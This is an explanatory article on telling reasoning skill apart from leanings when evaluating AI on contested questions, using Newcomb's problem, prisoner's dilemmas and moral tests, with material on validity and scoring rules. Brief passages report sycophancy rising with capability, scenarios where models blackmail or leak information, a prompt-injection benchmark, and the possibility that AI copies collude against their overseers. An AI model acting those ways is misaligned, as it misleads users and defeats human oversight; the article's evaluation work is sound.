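# Telling competence apart from disposition when evaluating AI on questions without agreed answers

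## What is being measured when an AI answers a contested question?

Evaluators test a language model by asking it questions and scoring its replies. A benchmark is a set of questions with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks use an answer key, which lists the responses that count as correct, and the score is the share of replies that match it. This works for arithmetic and for facts that people can look up, but it works badly for moral dilemmas, puzzles about rational choice and many policy questions, where informed people disagree and nobody can write a key that all of them would accept.

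A model will usually answer a contested question, and its answer depends on how well it reasons, which view it leans toward and how the evaluator worded the question. Wording alone can change the answer. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), a paper on moral reasoning in language models, describes work by Albrecht and colleagues, who reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. An evaluator cannot tell from a single score which of these three influences produced it. Most of the tools for measuring them separately come from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing.

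### Contested questions, competence and disposition

A contested question has no agreed answer. We have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for finding it, but we can make progress by considering and debating arguments, which can still be better or worse. This definition follows Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), whose paper *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* calls these "conceptual questions". Its examples include whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, whether humans have free will and whether a particular AI model is conscious.

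The first condition excludes questions that are merely hard. Someone may not know whether there is a fast way to split whole numbers into their prime factors, but can still know that a proof would settle it. Whether a chemical causes cancer is a question for experiment. The second condition excludes matters of taste, such as preferring red to blue. Many practical subjects include both contested questions and questions with an agreed way to settle them. In the theory of voting, people disagree about what properties a voting rule should have, but whether a given list of properties contradicts itself is a matter of logic.

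Competence is how well a model understands a question and reasons about it, whichever conclusion it reaches. Disposition is a model's stable tendency to favour certain answers or actions; some papers call it "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that is good at assigning staff to tasks to maximise productivity but has a bias about age or gender. It finds the best allocation only when those factors are absent, so its failure comes from the bias rather than from a lack of scheduling skill.

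The staffing case has a best allocation, so the bias shows up as an error. A leaning on a contested question need not be an error, which makes it harder to detect and to judge.

A stance is the position a model takes on one contested question or one group of them. It is evidence of a disposition only if the model keeps to it when the question is reworded. *Discerning What Matters* defines "moral competence" as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. This usage can mislead because it covers both good reasoning and good tendencies.

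### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, is a convenient test case because its numbers are simple and the disagreement about it is old. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the person chooses, a predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases has guessed the choice and fixed the contents of the opaque box. It put the million inside if it expected the person to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the person to take both.

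Evidential and causal decision theory are two theories of rational choice that can give opposite advice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises evidential decision theory as picking the action with the best "news value" and causal decision theory as picking the one with the best causal effect.

The evidential calculation weights each payoff by its probability given that the person has made the choice in question:

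- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theory therefore favors taking one box by a wide margin. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) generalizes the calculation to a predictor that is right with probability R. Taking one box has an expected value of R × $1,000,000, and taking two has an expected value of $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One box is therefore better whenever R is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

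Causal decision theory starts from the fact that the choice cannot change what is already in the box. Let p be the probability that the box contains the million. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who follow the evidential theory almost always leave as millionaires, while people who follow the causal theory almost never do. Defenders of two-boxing grant that learning you are a one-boxer would be good news, but deny that this is a reason to give up $1,000. Neal, who argues for taking two boxes in every scenario that current technology could create, concedes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of philosophers, 31% of the 1,071 who answered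 this question accepted or leaned toward one box, 39% accepted or leaned toward two, and 31% gave some other response (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*).

### Three test items from one puzzle

An evaluator could begin by asking what each theory recommends. This question has an agreed answer, since even a philosopher who rejects causal decision theory can say that it recommends taking both boxes. The evaluator can mark it like arithmetic, and it measures competence. Because the puzzle is famous, a model might simply have memorised which choice goes with which theory, but small changes to the set-up expose that. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, if both boxes are transparent and the person can see the million, the choice gives no further information about the contents, and the evidential theory also recommends taking both. If the predictor is right only half the time, Neal's formula gives $500,000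 for one box and $501,000 for two, so the evidential theory again recommends both. A model that had only memorised "evidential means one box" would get both variants wrong.

A second item has the AI judge how good a particular objection is. A usable example is Neal's objection to a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger that pokes fun at two-boxers. In the story, a game-show oracle asks a contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, she takes both boxes, and she goes home with $1,000. Neal objects that she knows how philosophy students choose and that this was the only question, so she can work out in advance that the opaque box is empty. Her situation then resembles the version with transparent boxes, where the two theories agree. A convinced one-boxer can accept that this damages the story and remain a one-boxer. An objection to one-boxing based only on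 the possibility that the predictor is wrong would be weak, because the calculation already allows for a 1% error.

Raters only partly agree on items of this second kind. Cooper and colleagues had experts rate 52 critiques of philosophical arguments. The experts were divided over the conclusion of one critique but still largely agreed about its strength. However, three disagreements were still large after hours of discussion, including one about how compelling an appeal to intuition was.

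The third item asks the model which option it would choose. It has no agreed answer, and what it can reveal is a stance.

A wrong answer to the first item and an unusual answer to the third call for different conclusions. If a model says causal decision theory recommends taking one box, it has made a mistake that both one-boxers and two-boxers would correct. But if it chooses one box itself, it agrees with about three in ten of the surveyed philosophers, and an evaluator who marked that choice wrong would be grading by personal opinion.

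The first item also helps to interpret the third. Imagine two models that both take one box. One states the two recommendations correctly, sets out the calculation and sides with the evidential theory. The other says that taking one box now will cause the predictor to have put the million there. Only the first model's choice is good evidence of a stance on the intended puzzle, because the second model has misread the set-up and might choose differently if corrected.

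People seem to behave this way. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments with a version of the puzzle in which participants take or refuse $1,000. In the first, which left open how the predictor worked, 84.8% of participants made the one-box choice. The second added a sentence explaining that the machine gathers information beforehand and asked four comprehension questions instead of two, and 66.3% made the two-box choice. The researchers suggest that many one-boxers in earlier studies thought their choice would change a prediction already made. The experiments also recruited from different online platforms and excluded most participants for failing the checks (244 of 343 in the first, 228 of 320 in the second), so it is uncertain how much of the change came from better understanding. Even so, the first result alone was weak evidence of the public's considered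 view of rational choice.

Even an informed choice of one box doesn't show why the model made it. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, but so does functional decision theory, a newer rival that asks how one would like every instance of one's own decision procedure to behave. When both boxes are transparent, only functional decision theory, of the two, still recommends taking one. An evaluator has to pose both versions to tell which theory a model's choices fit.

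### The vocabulary of measurement

Competence and disposition are constructs, meaning properties that evaluators cannot observe directly and must infer from test results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which one can measure directly. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence about the construct its makers meant to measure. Benchmark makers often present no such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles introducing language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity.

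Much of that evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and evaluators often compute it on rankings. If one test ranks four models A, B, C, D from best to worst and another ranks them A, C, B, D, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1 and exactly reversed rankings would give −1. With a correlation near 0, a model's rank on one test would be almost no help in predicting its rank on the other.

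Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large study. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks. It was 0.25 on four others that required free-form answers and accepted only exact matches, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. Both figures are rough because only three models appeared in both sets of results. Measurements of a model's stance can also be unreliable. If a model answering Newcomb's problem takes one box when that option is listed first but two boxes when it is listed second, the evaluator has no reliable measurement of its view.

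Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. Several benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, including MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024. If they do, models that score well on one should tend to score well on the others. To measure a disposition, Newcomb's problem could be paired with another puzzle, such as the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player must cooperate with or betray an opponent that runs the same code. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the player's cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate too, while causal decision theory recommends betrayal. If models differ in how far they lean toward evidential reasoning, those that take one box in Newcomb's problem should also tend to cooperate with a twin.

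Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs are not all measuring the same thing. Desai and colleagues found this evidence lacking for BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. Across the 53 models, rankings on BBQ's accuracy score tracked rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other tests of bias. The Newcomb items could fail in the same way. If models' rates of one-boxing very closely tracked their scores on the item asking what each theory recommends, the scores alone could not show that the two items measured different things. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959, puts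 both sorts of comparison in one table.

### Who needs the separation

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note in *Beyond Verdicts* that developers increasingly deploy language models as moral advisors and as agents that make ethical decisions, while existing evaluations mostly check whether a model's judgments match those of humans. Someone who asks a model whether to report a colleague's misconduct needs to know more than that. If the model reasons well but leans toward loyalty, the person can allow for that leaning and still use its reasons. But agreement with most people on this case is no ground for trusting a model that reasons badly on a less familiar one. The stakes are higher when a model decides for others, as in allocating organ transplants, an example the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives in its account of a *Nature* paper by one of its researchers and colleagues at Google DeepMind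 and elsewhere. The paper calls for proof of moral competence before anyone relies on such a system.

People who delegate philosophical or policy research to a model depend mainly on its competence, but they have no answer key for checking its conclusions. The model's disposition can mislead them even if everything it says is true, for instance if it looks harder for objections to one side than to the other. Cooper and colleagues, who want AI to help people reason about conceptual questions, chose to evaluate arguments because they hold that arguments are easier to assess than bottom-line conclusions.

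People who audit a model's values want to measure its disposition, and differences in competence can confound the measurement. Romero and colleagues cite the EU's AI Code of Practice among the sources suggesting that evaluators consider propensities. Newcomb's problem has practical relevance for auditors. MacDermott and colleagues observe that others can copy or inspect an AI system's code, so it may meet near-copies of itself and accurate predictors far more often than a human does. Some safety proposals rely on several AI systems policing one another, in the hope that each will find it best to betray the rest. Systems that treat their own choice as evidence about their copies' choices could instead cooperate with one another against their overseers. Auditors therefore have reason to find out which option a model would choose, even though no choice counts as correct, and they have to rule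 out that the model simply misunderstood the question.

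## How can one score mix skill with preference?

A score mixes skill with preference when a change in either can change the score. An evaluator can cause this by how they write the answer key, how they handle confused or missing answers, or which formula they use to turn answers into a number. Some of the mixing may also happen inside the model.

### Answer keys with a view built in

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect (betray the other). Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Mutual defection is the game's equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a one-shot version of this game and uses the defection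 rate as its score.

Knowing that defection is the equilibrium in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is a competence, and an evaluator could test it by asking for the equilibrium. But a model that knows this may still choose to cooperate. Zhou and colleagues had copies of the same model play one another, so a model that recognised its opponent as a copy would face the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. The benchmark's answer key counts that choice as irrational, although philosophers disagree about whether it is. Another part of the benchmark rewards high joint payoffs, for instance in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats forever. Game theory can justify the difference, because cooperation can be an equilibrium when play never ends. Still, a model inclined to cooperate will lose points in the first part and gain them in the second.

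In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of prisoner's dilemmas, so it would score 5% on a test that counted defection as the correct answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated significantly less and would score higher. Perhaps o1 was better at finding the equilibrium, but at least part of the difference looks like preference, because o1 also gave less in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much to give another who has no say and there is no opponent's move to anticipate.

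*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a starker case among 25 models from seven providers. Their scores for coordination and strategic depth were close together, but their cooperation rates in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same prompt ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's models all fell between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. If an answer key counted defection as correct, the models would score between 28.5% and 98.5%, and a reader would infer a large gap in rationality between models that play other games about equally well.

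Keys for moral questions can have the same fault. The psychologist James Rest's Defining Issues Test presents a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and 12 considerations that might bear on it. The respondent ranks the four most important. The test draws on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people at stage 4 appeal to law and social order and people at stages 5 and 6 appeal to rights and universal principles. A consideration from stage 5 or 6 earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth, and the scorer multiplies the total by 10. If only the first and third choices come from those stages, the score is 60. A respondent whose four choices are all about law and order gets 0, however good their reasons.

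*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) used this score to measure the "moral reasoning ability" of seven models, and found that GPT-4 scored at the level of typical graduate students. Critics had already argued in 1983 that the score mostly reflects liberal or conservative politics rather than ability. *Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, which defends the underlying theory, accepts that ideology contributes to the score but holds that "higher is better" in a philosophical sense. That is a respectable position in ethics, but anyone who rejects it has to treat the score as partly a measure of a model's moral stance.

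Test makers can also build a view into a test by accident. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews 25 years of work on a questionnaire about people's willingness to weigh evidence against their own views. Respondents earned points for agreeing that "beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". Stanovich and Toplak came to suspect that religious people took "beliefs" to mean their faith, while secular people thought of something easier to give up, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coke. In one study they cite, replacing "belief" with "opinion" weakened the correlation between the open-mindedness score and religious belief from −0.42 to −0.20. They suggest that they missed the problem because everyone writing the items was secular.

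### Misunderstanding that looks like moderation

GPT-3 did no better than random on the Defining Issues Test. It may have given little weight to rights and principles, or it may not have followed the task. The test includes a partial check for not following the task. A few of the considerations it asks respondents to rate are deliberate nonsense, and a respondent who rates them highly is probably not following. Most tests of stance have no such check, so a confused model can appear to hold a moderate view.

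Suppose that each item on a test has two options, A and B, which represent opposing views. A model understands a share u of the items. Among those it picks A on a share s, and on the rest it guesses, picking A half the time. Its overall rate of picking A is then:

rate = us + (1 − u)/2

Suppose two models both have s = 0.9, meaning that each picks A on 90% of the items it understands. The first understands half the items and guesses at random on the rest, so it picks A at a rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The second understands all of them and picks A at a rate of 0.90. An evaluator who compares these rates would conclude that the more capable model leans more strongly toward A, although both models have the same lean.

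Rearranging the formula shows why:

rate − 1/2 = u(s − 1/2)

Misunderstanding multiplies the score's distance from an even split by u, the share of items the model understands. A rate of 0.70 could come from a strong lean (s = 0.9) in a model that understands only half the items, or from a mild lean (s = 0.7) in a model that understands all of them.

An evaluator who knows u can solve for s. Comprehension questions about the same items would give an estimate of u, but solving for s means dividing by u, which magnifies any error in the rate. On a test of 100 items, the standard error of the rate is about 0.05. If the model understands a fifth of the items, the error in s is about 0.25, which is too large to distinguish a strong lean from a weak one.

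The formula also assumes that a confused model guesses evenly. Many models favour "yes" or whichever option comes first, and some misreadings push everyone toward the same answer. If g is the rate at which a model picks A on items it misunderstands, the formula becomes u·s + (1 − u)·g. In an invented example, informed respondents take one box in Newcomb's problem 40% of the time, while those who think their choice fills the box do so 85% of the time. A group in which a quarter understand the puzzle would one-box at a rate of about 0.74. If everyone understood it, the rate would fall to 0.40, and the majority would take both boxes.

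This matters for explaining where chatbots get their political leanings. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five base models, which developers had trained only to continue text, did not show this lean. The later training may have created it, but 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, against 11% for the chat models. Rozado also checked the software that sorted responses into the tests' answer options, and it agreed with his own reading 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% of the time for base models. He therefore calls the base-model results inconclusive. If the later training raised u from 0.5 to 1 and left s at 0.9, it would produce this kind of shift away from the centre. *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*,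 also by Rozado, again found base models closer to the centre, though still mildly left of it, and repeated the warning about incoherent answers.

### Refusals and invalid answers

A scoring rule can easily count a refusal to answer as a middle position, even though the model didn't take that position. For example, a test might give 2 points for strong agreement, 1 for mild agreement and 0 for a neutral reply. If the evaluator counts refusals as neutral, a model that strongly agrees with half the statements and declines the others will average 1, the same as a model that mildly agrees with all of them.

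Refusals were common in Rozado's study. A third of GPT-4's responses were invalid, mostly because they were disclaimers of any political preference. Rozado asked again up to ten times and then left the item blank, except on three tests that required complete answers, where he chose an answer at random. He did this for only 105 of 96,240 items, too few to affect the results. The retries matter more for interpretation, because a model that answers on the tenth attempt gets the same score as one that gives the same answer immediately. Willingness to take a position is also a disposition, but it shows only in the refusal rate.

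The Defining Issues Test lets respondents answer "can't decide", and its users treat a high share of these answers as a sign that the person has trouble processing moral information. A language model could give the same answer because it is confused, because it has judged that the reasons balance, or because it was trained to stay neutral. Most of the models Tanmay and colleagues tested would not respond to one dilemma, about a doctor who might give a suffering patient an overdose, so the researchers had to drop it.

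Invalid answers can reverse a ranking. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. On that benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave valid output on only 116 of 300 items, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 297.

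| How the scorer treats invalid output | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 31.9% | 71.0% |
| Counts it as a failure to resist | 12.3% | 70.3% |
| Counts it as safe | 73.7% | 71.3% |

The small model looks slightly safer than the large one under the last rule, mostly because the small model's output was unusable. This error also depends on skill, since models that scored higher on knowledge tests produced valid output more often (a correlation of 0.55).

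Another of the audited benchmarks measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Of the 18 models Wang and colleagues could compare on all three main benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on this one. The score does not measure how much of that result came from unwillingness and how much from inability.

### Scoring rules that reward a constant answer

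In R-Judge, a third benchmark in the audit, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Of the 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum.

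A program that labels every record "unsafe" without reading it catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π), or 0.690 when π is 0.527. Wang and colleagues found that this F1 was higher than that of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

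F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records, the best rate of any model, but missed many unsafe ones and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly everything and passed only 4% of the safe records, yet its published rates imply an F1 of about 0.70. The two scores are almost the same even though o3-mini leans towards passing records and Llama towards flagging them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, separates the models clearly. It is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, while always giving the same answer would score 0.50.

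A defection key has the same weakness in a more extreme form, because a player that always defects gets full marks without looking at the game. Moral tests may have this weakness too. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 answers to six moral dilemmas from 13 models and had an AI judge assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages. The judge put 86% of them in stages 5 and 6, where only about a fifth of human answers fall. The average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas, and the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Larger models tended to score higher, but the averages of all 13 models were within one stage of each other.

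Kasat and colleagues suspect that training taught the models to talk about rights and principles whatever the dilemma. Some models justified a choice that suited a lower stage with high-stage reasoning, which supports the suspicion. The uniform scores don't prove it, since a model could actually be applying the same principles to all six cases. But if nearly every model gets top marks for one style of answer, the marks are a poor guide to which models reason well.

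### A shared internal scale for what is good and what is true

Better answer keys and scoring rules would not help if a model's reasoning and its leanings shared some of the same internal mechanisms. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found some evidence of such sharing in eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

They worked mostly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They asked it to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then found the direction along which these numbers varied most from statement to statement. A statement's position along that direction closely predicted whether the model would support it (correlation 0.89).

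Next they steered the model by adding multiples of this direction to its activations as it ran. Steering toward "support" also made the model rate news headlines more positively. It shifted the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana", so it was not disturbing the model's choices in general.

More surprisingly, Lu and colleagues claim that the same direction also encodes truth. They had the model judge simple statements about alphabetical order and extracted a second direction from those activations. The statements' positions on the two directions correlated at 0.995. That figure overstates the overlap, because the directions themselves correlated at 0.64 in this model and between 0.38 and 0.80 across all eight models. Two different directions can sort simple statements almost identically if the statements differ mainly in one respect.

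In seven of the eight models, the direction predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones, so "truth" is also too strong a word for what it tracks. For Gemma 2 9B, which got about half the statements right, the direction predicted the model's answers perfectly and the correct ones much less well. The models seem to share a scale of endorsement, which covers both approving of something and accepting it as fact.

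Even so, steering along this scale damaged reasoning. When Lu and colleagues pushed a model toward a wrong answer about alphabetical order, it often invented a supporting step, such as that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". They also asked for critical evaluations of 30 disputed claims, such as that aliens have visited Earth. An AI judge rated 66.7% of the arguments as sound at the strongest push toward opposition and 36.7% at the strongest push toward support. The gap between these figures is hard to interpret because several of the claims were conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, which are harder to defend than to attack, and because graders can favour conclusions they share. The decline toward both extremes is more informative, because it means that an intervention aimed at a model's stance can lower its reasoning score without changing its knowledge.

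The experiments do not show how often this happens without steering. Pushing a model's activations may cause errors that an ordinary leaning would not. Lu and colleagues expect the scale to matter little when a model has no claim to accept or reject, as when it works out 3 + 8, but they did not test this. If they are right, evaluators could measure competence more cleanly by asking a model for an answer than by asking whether it agrees with one.

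### Checking a score against general capability

If a test of values or safety actually measures skill, models that do well on ordinary benchmarks should do well on it too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) turned this into a standard check in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into a single capability score for each model, using the weights that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). They used this score as an estimate of the general capability factor and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer.

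ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, correlated with capability at 0.82. TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions, correlated at 0.81. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present gains on tests like ETHICS and TruthfulQA as progress in safety when the models have merely become more capable. Tests of behaviour correlated negatively with capability. The correlation was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which looks at harmful and power-seeking conduct in text adventure games. It was −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion back, which means the more capable models of that time were more sycophantic.

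Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not guarantee that a benchmark is sound, and the misunderstanding formula gives one reason. Suppose half the models in a sample lean toward A with s = 0.9 and the other half lean toward B with s = 0.1. As understanding improves, the first group's rate rises toward 0.9 and the second group's falls toward 0.1. The two trends cancel across the whole sample, so the correlation between rate and understanding is about zero, even though misunderstanding has distorted nearly every score. A high correlation might mean that the test measures skill, that all the models share a view but only the more capable ones understand the test well enough to express it, or that more capable models have actually come to hold a different view.

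Partial correlation takes the check a step further. It measures how closely two scores go together once the evaluator has removed what a third score can predict about each. If x and y are two test scores, z is capability and r stands for the correlation between a pair, then:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose two tests of caution correlate with each other at 0.56, and with capability at 0.8 and 0.7. Since 0.8 × 0.7 is also 0.56, the partial correlation between the tests, controlling for capability, is zero, and capability can account for all the agreement between them. If each test correlated with capability at only 0.3, the partial correlation would be about 0.52, and the tests would share something that capability does not explain.

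The adjustment removes only the capability that the evaluator has measured. Wang and colleagues used the average of two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, which do not cover planning or tool use. The adjustment also cannot recover the s of the formula, because it subtracts a trend, whereas misunderstanding multiplies a lean by u.

Wang and colleagues' audit shows how much the correlations depend on the choice of score and models. On R-Judge, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of safe records that a model correctly passed, calculated from the same answers, correlated with it at only 0.16. In an early comparison of seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When seven models were drawn at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws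 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

One association remained after adjusting for capability. Models that completed less of the harmful tasks also gave less help on a separate test of whether a model can be talked out of its refusals, with a partial correlation of 0.72. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence of convergent validity for that disposition, not of safety in general. Wang and colleagues also tested a larger group of about 40 models in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the more knowledgeable models, the share of decisions that avoided both ranged from 1% to 100%. Knowledge scores alone do not determine how a model behaves, although they may miss other skills that matter in such scenarios.

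The audit's null results are much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues tested whether the three main safety scores predicted a model's success at ordinary customer-service tasks beyond what its knowledge scores already predicted. They detected no such association, but the study was too small to show that the safety tests measure something separate from skill. With 18 models, a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the study would probably miss a correlation of 0.4. For the harmful-task score, the estimate was −0.23, with an interval from −0.79 to +0.23, so there could still be a strong link between completing harmful tasks and being good at tasks in general.

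Discriminant validity requires evidence that a correlation is small, and failing to detect one in a small sample is not enough. By the usual approximation, a study needs about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Even that number assumes the models are independent, but models from the same developer often share training data and methods.

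## How does a multitrait-multimethod matrix test whether two traits are distinct?

Two tests can correlate because they measure the same trait or because they use the same format. Suppose a test of reasoning and a test of values are both multiple-choice, and the option that earns points often comes first on both. A tendency to pick the first option will then raise a model's scores on both tests, regardless of its reasoning ability or values. Testing more models would give a more precise estimate of the correlation but would not reveal its cause.

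Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines the trait being measured with the method used to measure it. An evaluator who uses only one trait or only one method cannot separate the trait's contribution to a score from the method's. They therefore called for measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and making a table of the correlations between all the scores.

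The methods should differ as much as possible. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between very similar measures of a trait and validity as agreement between very different ones. If a model takes one box in two versions of a multiple-choice question, that is mostly evidence of reliability. If it also takes one box when playing a game for points, that is evidence of validity.

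### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether skill in decision-theoretic reasoning is distinct from a leaning toward one-boxing, and measures both in 100 models using three methods.

- Multiple choice: the skill score is the share of correct answers about what each theory recommends in variants of Newcomb's problem. The leaning score is the share of problems in which the model picks one box as its own choice.
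- Free text: the model writes an analysis of each problem. One group of graders marks the quality of the reasoning, and another rates how strongly the analysis favours one box.
- Scenario: the model plays a simulated game for points. The skill score comes from rounds in which evidential and causal decision theory agree. In half of these the predictor is no better than a coin toss, so both theories recommend taking both boxes. In the other half a fee makes the transparent box worth less than nothing, so both recommend leaving it. The leaning score is the rate of one-boxing in the remaining rounds, where the predictor is accurate and the theories disagree.

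All the correlations in this matrix are invented:

| | Skill, choice | Leaning, choice | Skill, text | Leaning, text | Skill, scenario | Leaning, scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, choice | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Leaning, choice | 0.28 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Skill, text | **0.60** | 0.14 | (0.80) | | | |
| Leaning, text | 0.12 | **0.56** | 0.31 | (0.80) | | |
| Skill, scenario | **0.55** | 0.09 | **0.52** | 0.12 | (0.75) | |
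| Leaning, scenario | 0.10 | **0.48** | 0.11 | **0.50** | 0.21 | (0.70) |

The matrix has four kinds of cell:

- The values in brackets are reliabilities, for which trait and method are both the same ("monotrait-monomethod").
- The bold values compare the same trait across different methods ("monotrait-heteromethod"). These are the validity values.
- The values 0.28, 0.31 and 0.21 compare different traits measured by the same method ("heterotrait-monomethod").
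- The other six values, from 0.09 to 0.14, compare different traits measured by different methods ("heterotrait-heteromethod").

Campbell and Fiske applied four criteria, of which the first concerns convergent validity and the rest discriminant validity.

1. The validity values should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to take seriously. Here they run from 0.48 to 0.60.
2. Each validity value should exceed the correlations that its two measures have with a different trait measured by a different method. The lowest validity value is 0.48 and the highest such correlation is 0.14.
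3. Each validity value should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The highest of these is 0.31, so the matrix passes again.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the evaluator uses. With two traits there is only one relationship to check, and it is weakly positive throughout. A third trait, such as wordiness, would make this a real test.

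The matrix also gives a rough estimate of method variance. Skill and leaning correlate at 0.28 when both scores come from multiple-choice questions, but at about 0.13 when one comes from multiple choice and the other from free text. If the tests are about equally reliable, the difference of 0.15 is due to the shared question format.

### Two ways to fail

With five cells changed, the scenario leaning score correlates at only 0.05 and 0.08 with the other two leaning scores, but at 0.42, 0.40 and 0.50 with the three skill scores. The first criterion fails. Campbell and Fiske listed three possible explanations for a failure of this kind: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or there is no single trait to measure because the tendency depends on the situation.

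The rest of the matrix helps to choose between these possibilities. The multiple-choice and free-text leaning scores still correlate at 0.56, so they probably measure something in common. The scenario score correlates with skill under every method, which suggests that it measures skill instead of leaning. Perhaps weaker models lose track of the predictor during the game and take both boxes by default. The evaluator should then fix the scenario before concluding anything about how models act on their views.

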